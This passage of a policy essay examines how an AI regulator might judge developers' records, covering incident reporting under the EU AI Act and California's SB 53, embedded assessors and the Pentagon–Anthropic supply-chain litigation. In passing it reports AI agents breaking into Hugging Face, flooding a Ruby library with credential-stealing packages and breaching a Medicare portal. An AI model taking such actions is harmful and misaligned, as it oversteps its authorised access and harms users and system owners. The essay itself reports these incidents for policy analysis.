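That programme failed at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had flown 46 planes without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and the airline kept flying the planes for several more days. Two FAA inspectors later told Congress, and Southwest paid a $7.5 million penalty. Protected reporting can hide misconduct if the official who receives the reports is too friendly with the company.

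An AI regulator could adapt the idea by not adding points to a developer's record for near misses it reports promptly. The regulator would still count serious harm, lies, and any failure that recurred after the developer claimed to have fixed it. It would lose some useful evidence, but without this protection developers would probably hide many of their near misses anyway. It could also still count the developer's response to each near miss.

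### What developers have to report

OpenAI has published many of its agents' failures, but outsiders can't tell how many it left out, or whether a rival that published fewer also had fewer. To compare developers fairly, a regulator would need all of them to report the same things.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest, requiring developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". But the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property"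 appears to mean physical objects, and OpenAI's agents didn't damage any.

The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither is binding. A second gap is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI on July 9, was also involved, which gives the EU a stronger claim.

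OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. It didn't report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. LawAI suspects that the unclear definition is partly to blame. If so, a regulator shouldn't treat a failure to report as concealment, because a developer conceals an incident only if it should have known that it had to report it.

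California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents more narrowly. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if somebody dies or is injured. If a foreign government stole a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell California. LawAI recommends replacing such conditions with events that anyone can recognize, such as a stolen model, an escape from the developer's controls or a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, whether or not harm follows. It also wants developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because a developer could otherwise avoid reporting them by not looking for them.

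With a wide definition, the regulator would receive many minor reports and need staff to find the serious ones. A heavy penalty for concealment would make this worse, because cautious developers would report every glitch. The regulator could reduce the burden by accepting a short form for near misses and requiring a full investigation only when it saw a pattern.

### Assessors inside the companies

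Outside assessors who work inside a company can make concealment riskier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares the METR staff it gave employee-like access to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

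These assessors are only partly comparable to bank examiners, who work for the government and have a legal right to see a bank's records. The assessors rely on an agreement with the company, so an incident outside the agreed scope could stay hidden, and an assessor that publishes something damaging may worry about losing access. The redactions can also matter a great deal, as they did in METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

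Anthropic's worry about helping others accelerate is a reason to keep evidence from the public, but not from a regulator. A law could let companies redact what they publish if they gave the regulator the full version, a list of the redactions, and the reason for each.

If assessors' findings became part of a developer's record, a company that refused to admit assessors would look better than one that let them in. Congress would therefore have to require assessors at every large developer, or at least treat a refusal as a reason for closer scrutiny. The FRONTIER Act's licensed inspectors would solve this problem for the largest developers. But few people can do this work, and METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI.

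### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government punished the AI developer Anthropic, largely because officials said they couldn't trust it. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good relationship at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

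That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", because it didn't want a supplier to be able to veto military operations. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing laws weren't written for. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

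On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

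Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the justification. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an executive who had questioned how the military was using Claude. Anthropic replied that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It had also told the Pentagon that it didn't object to the operation in question.

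Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. By then the government had stopped arguing that the company could interfere with an installed model and argued instead that it might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that the company had ever tried this, and noted that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. She also doubted that officials believed their own warnings, because the day after the designation Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

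The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second statute on September 25 by a 2–1 vote. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing, "The Department reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design." The majority pointed out that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version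 indefinitely. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the two statutes. Lin considered a statute that covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system. The D.C. Circuit considered one that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", in a list with words such as "sabotage", had to mean something deceptive, and that Congress hadn't meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its terms. LawAI adds that under the majority's reading, a software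 company could become a security risk by ending support for an old product.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

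The Pentagon's worry had some basis, because testing can't reveal everything about a model. But its evidence was that Anthropic had refused a term, asked a question and complained in public. None of that is deception or sabotage, and telling a customer what a product may not be used for is closer to candour. The Pentagon may still prefer another supplier, as Lin accepted. A licensing agency should need much stronger grounds to withdraw a licence, because a company can replace a lost customer but can't build frontier models without a licence.

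### Secret standards

Officials have even more room for favouritism when nobody else can read the standard. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of how the Trump administration could abuse its unpublished framework for frontier models. It could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats, or it could block one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's because the president's family had invested in that competitor. The Center accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants any restriction to come with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to override it.

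The administration's answer, in the June executive order, is that the framework is voluntary and the order creates no licensing requirement. That denial only limits how agencies may read one section of the order. It doesn't stop them from using other powers, as they did ten days later with export controls.

The government could reasonably keep its exact tests of hacking ability secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests, and attackers might learn from them what to try. It could still publish who decides, what level of danger triggers a restriction and how a company can appeal. There is even less reason to hide the criteria for judging a developer's record, because a developer can't change its past conduct after reading them.

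### What the Constitution allows

The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away something important. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the burden on the government. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to Hesai, a sensor manufacturer that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that the government must first disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing, unless the government can show a particular need for urgency.

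Lin thought Anthropic's case showed why a hearing before the designation matters, because the company could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about its access to installed models. Five weeks after *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly and could hear Anthropic afterwards. An AI law should therefore specify when officials may act before a hearing, instead of leaving that to judges. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) see little difficulty with due process in a licensing system, but advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

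The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named or easily identified party without a trial. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. Officials feared that Russian intelligence could use Kaspersky's access to American computers, with or without the company's cooperation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the ban in 2018 because its purpose was to protect government networks rather than to punish Kaspersky.

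Kaspersky lost one customer and could still sell to others. A law that named a developer and barred it from training frontier models would be much harder to defend, because it would end the company's main business. Congress could avoid most of this legal risk by writing general criteria and leaving an agency to apply them. But the criteria would have to be truly general, because a rule that disqualified any developer whose agents had attacked a model-sharing platform in July 2026 would obviously target a particular company.

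Free speech is the least settled of these limits. In the 1990s a researcher, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish encryption software, and a federal court ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by requiring a licence to export it. The case set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if it does protect models, they expect courts to accept a licensing system with good procedures. They expect a law that classified AI research as secret to have far more trouble in court, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

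Good procedures would include clear criteria and short deadlines. The Supreme Court ruled in 1965 that a film censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban. In 1988 it struck down a city's rule that let the mayor refuse permits for newspaper boxes on almost any ground. If courts treat releasing a model as speech, a clause such as New York's, under which officials judge whether a developer commands "the confidence of the community", would be at serious risk of being struck down. Even if they don't, officials can't punish a developer for criticizing them by refusing it a licence.

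### Choosing the safeguards

Each safeguard takes time or leaves some misconduct out:

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Protected reporting | Developers hiding near misses | The record omits some warning signs |
| Published criteria | Officials choosing a target first and a reason later | New kinds of misconduct don't count until somebody updates the list |
| Adjudicated findings | Officials treating accusations as facts | Cases can take years, and settled ones may never count |
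| Written reasons | Officials changing their explanation later | Some delay, and secret evidence needs separate handling |
| An independent body | Politicians directing decisions, and developers fearing to report | Slower coordination with security agencies |
| Court review | Unlawful decisions remaining in force | Months of delay, with judges who often defer on national security |

Published criteria probably matter most, because the other safeguards depend on them. A court can enforce only the standard that Congress wrote, and the D.C. Circuit relied on one broad verb to uphold a designation without any evidence of bad intent. Written reasons are the least burdensome safeguard. Lin could see the government's case change because Michael had put his first explanation in writing and then, in two declarations a week apart, dropped the claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation.

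Requiring an adjudicated finding also makes it less risky for developers to report their own harms, because a report can't count against them until someone has investigated it. The regulator could make the finding itself after a hearing, as the FDA can, without going to court.

An independent body would reduce both concealment and political misuse, since a developer that fears political retaliation has more reason to hide incidents. NASA, rather than the FAA, receives pilots' reports for a similar reason. Congress could likewise have one agency collect incident reports and another decide on permissions. But legal independence may not be enough. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, which Congress had designed to be independent.

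Court review is the slowest safeguard, although judges can act quickly at first. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 23 days after the formal designation, but her final ruling took another five months, and the D.C. Circuit's case was still open in November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court described the company's losses as a "relatively contained risk" and was unwilling to interfere during a war. OpenAI's limits on the release of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested, lasted only 12 days, so even a fast court would probably have ruled too late.

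Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI. That is a good reason to let a regulator stop a dangerous model first and hold the hearing within days, but a much weaker reason to skip the hearing when the case rests on a developer's record, because past conduct won't become more dangerous while the developer prepares its answer.
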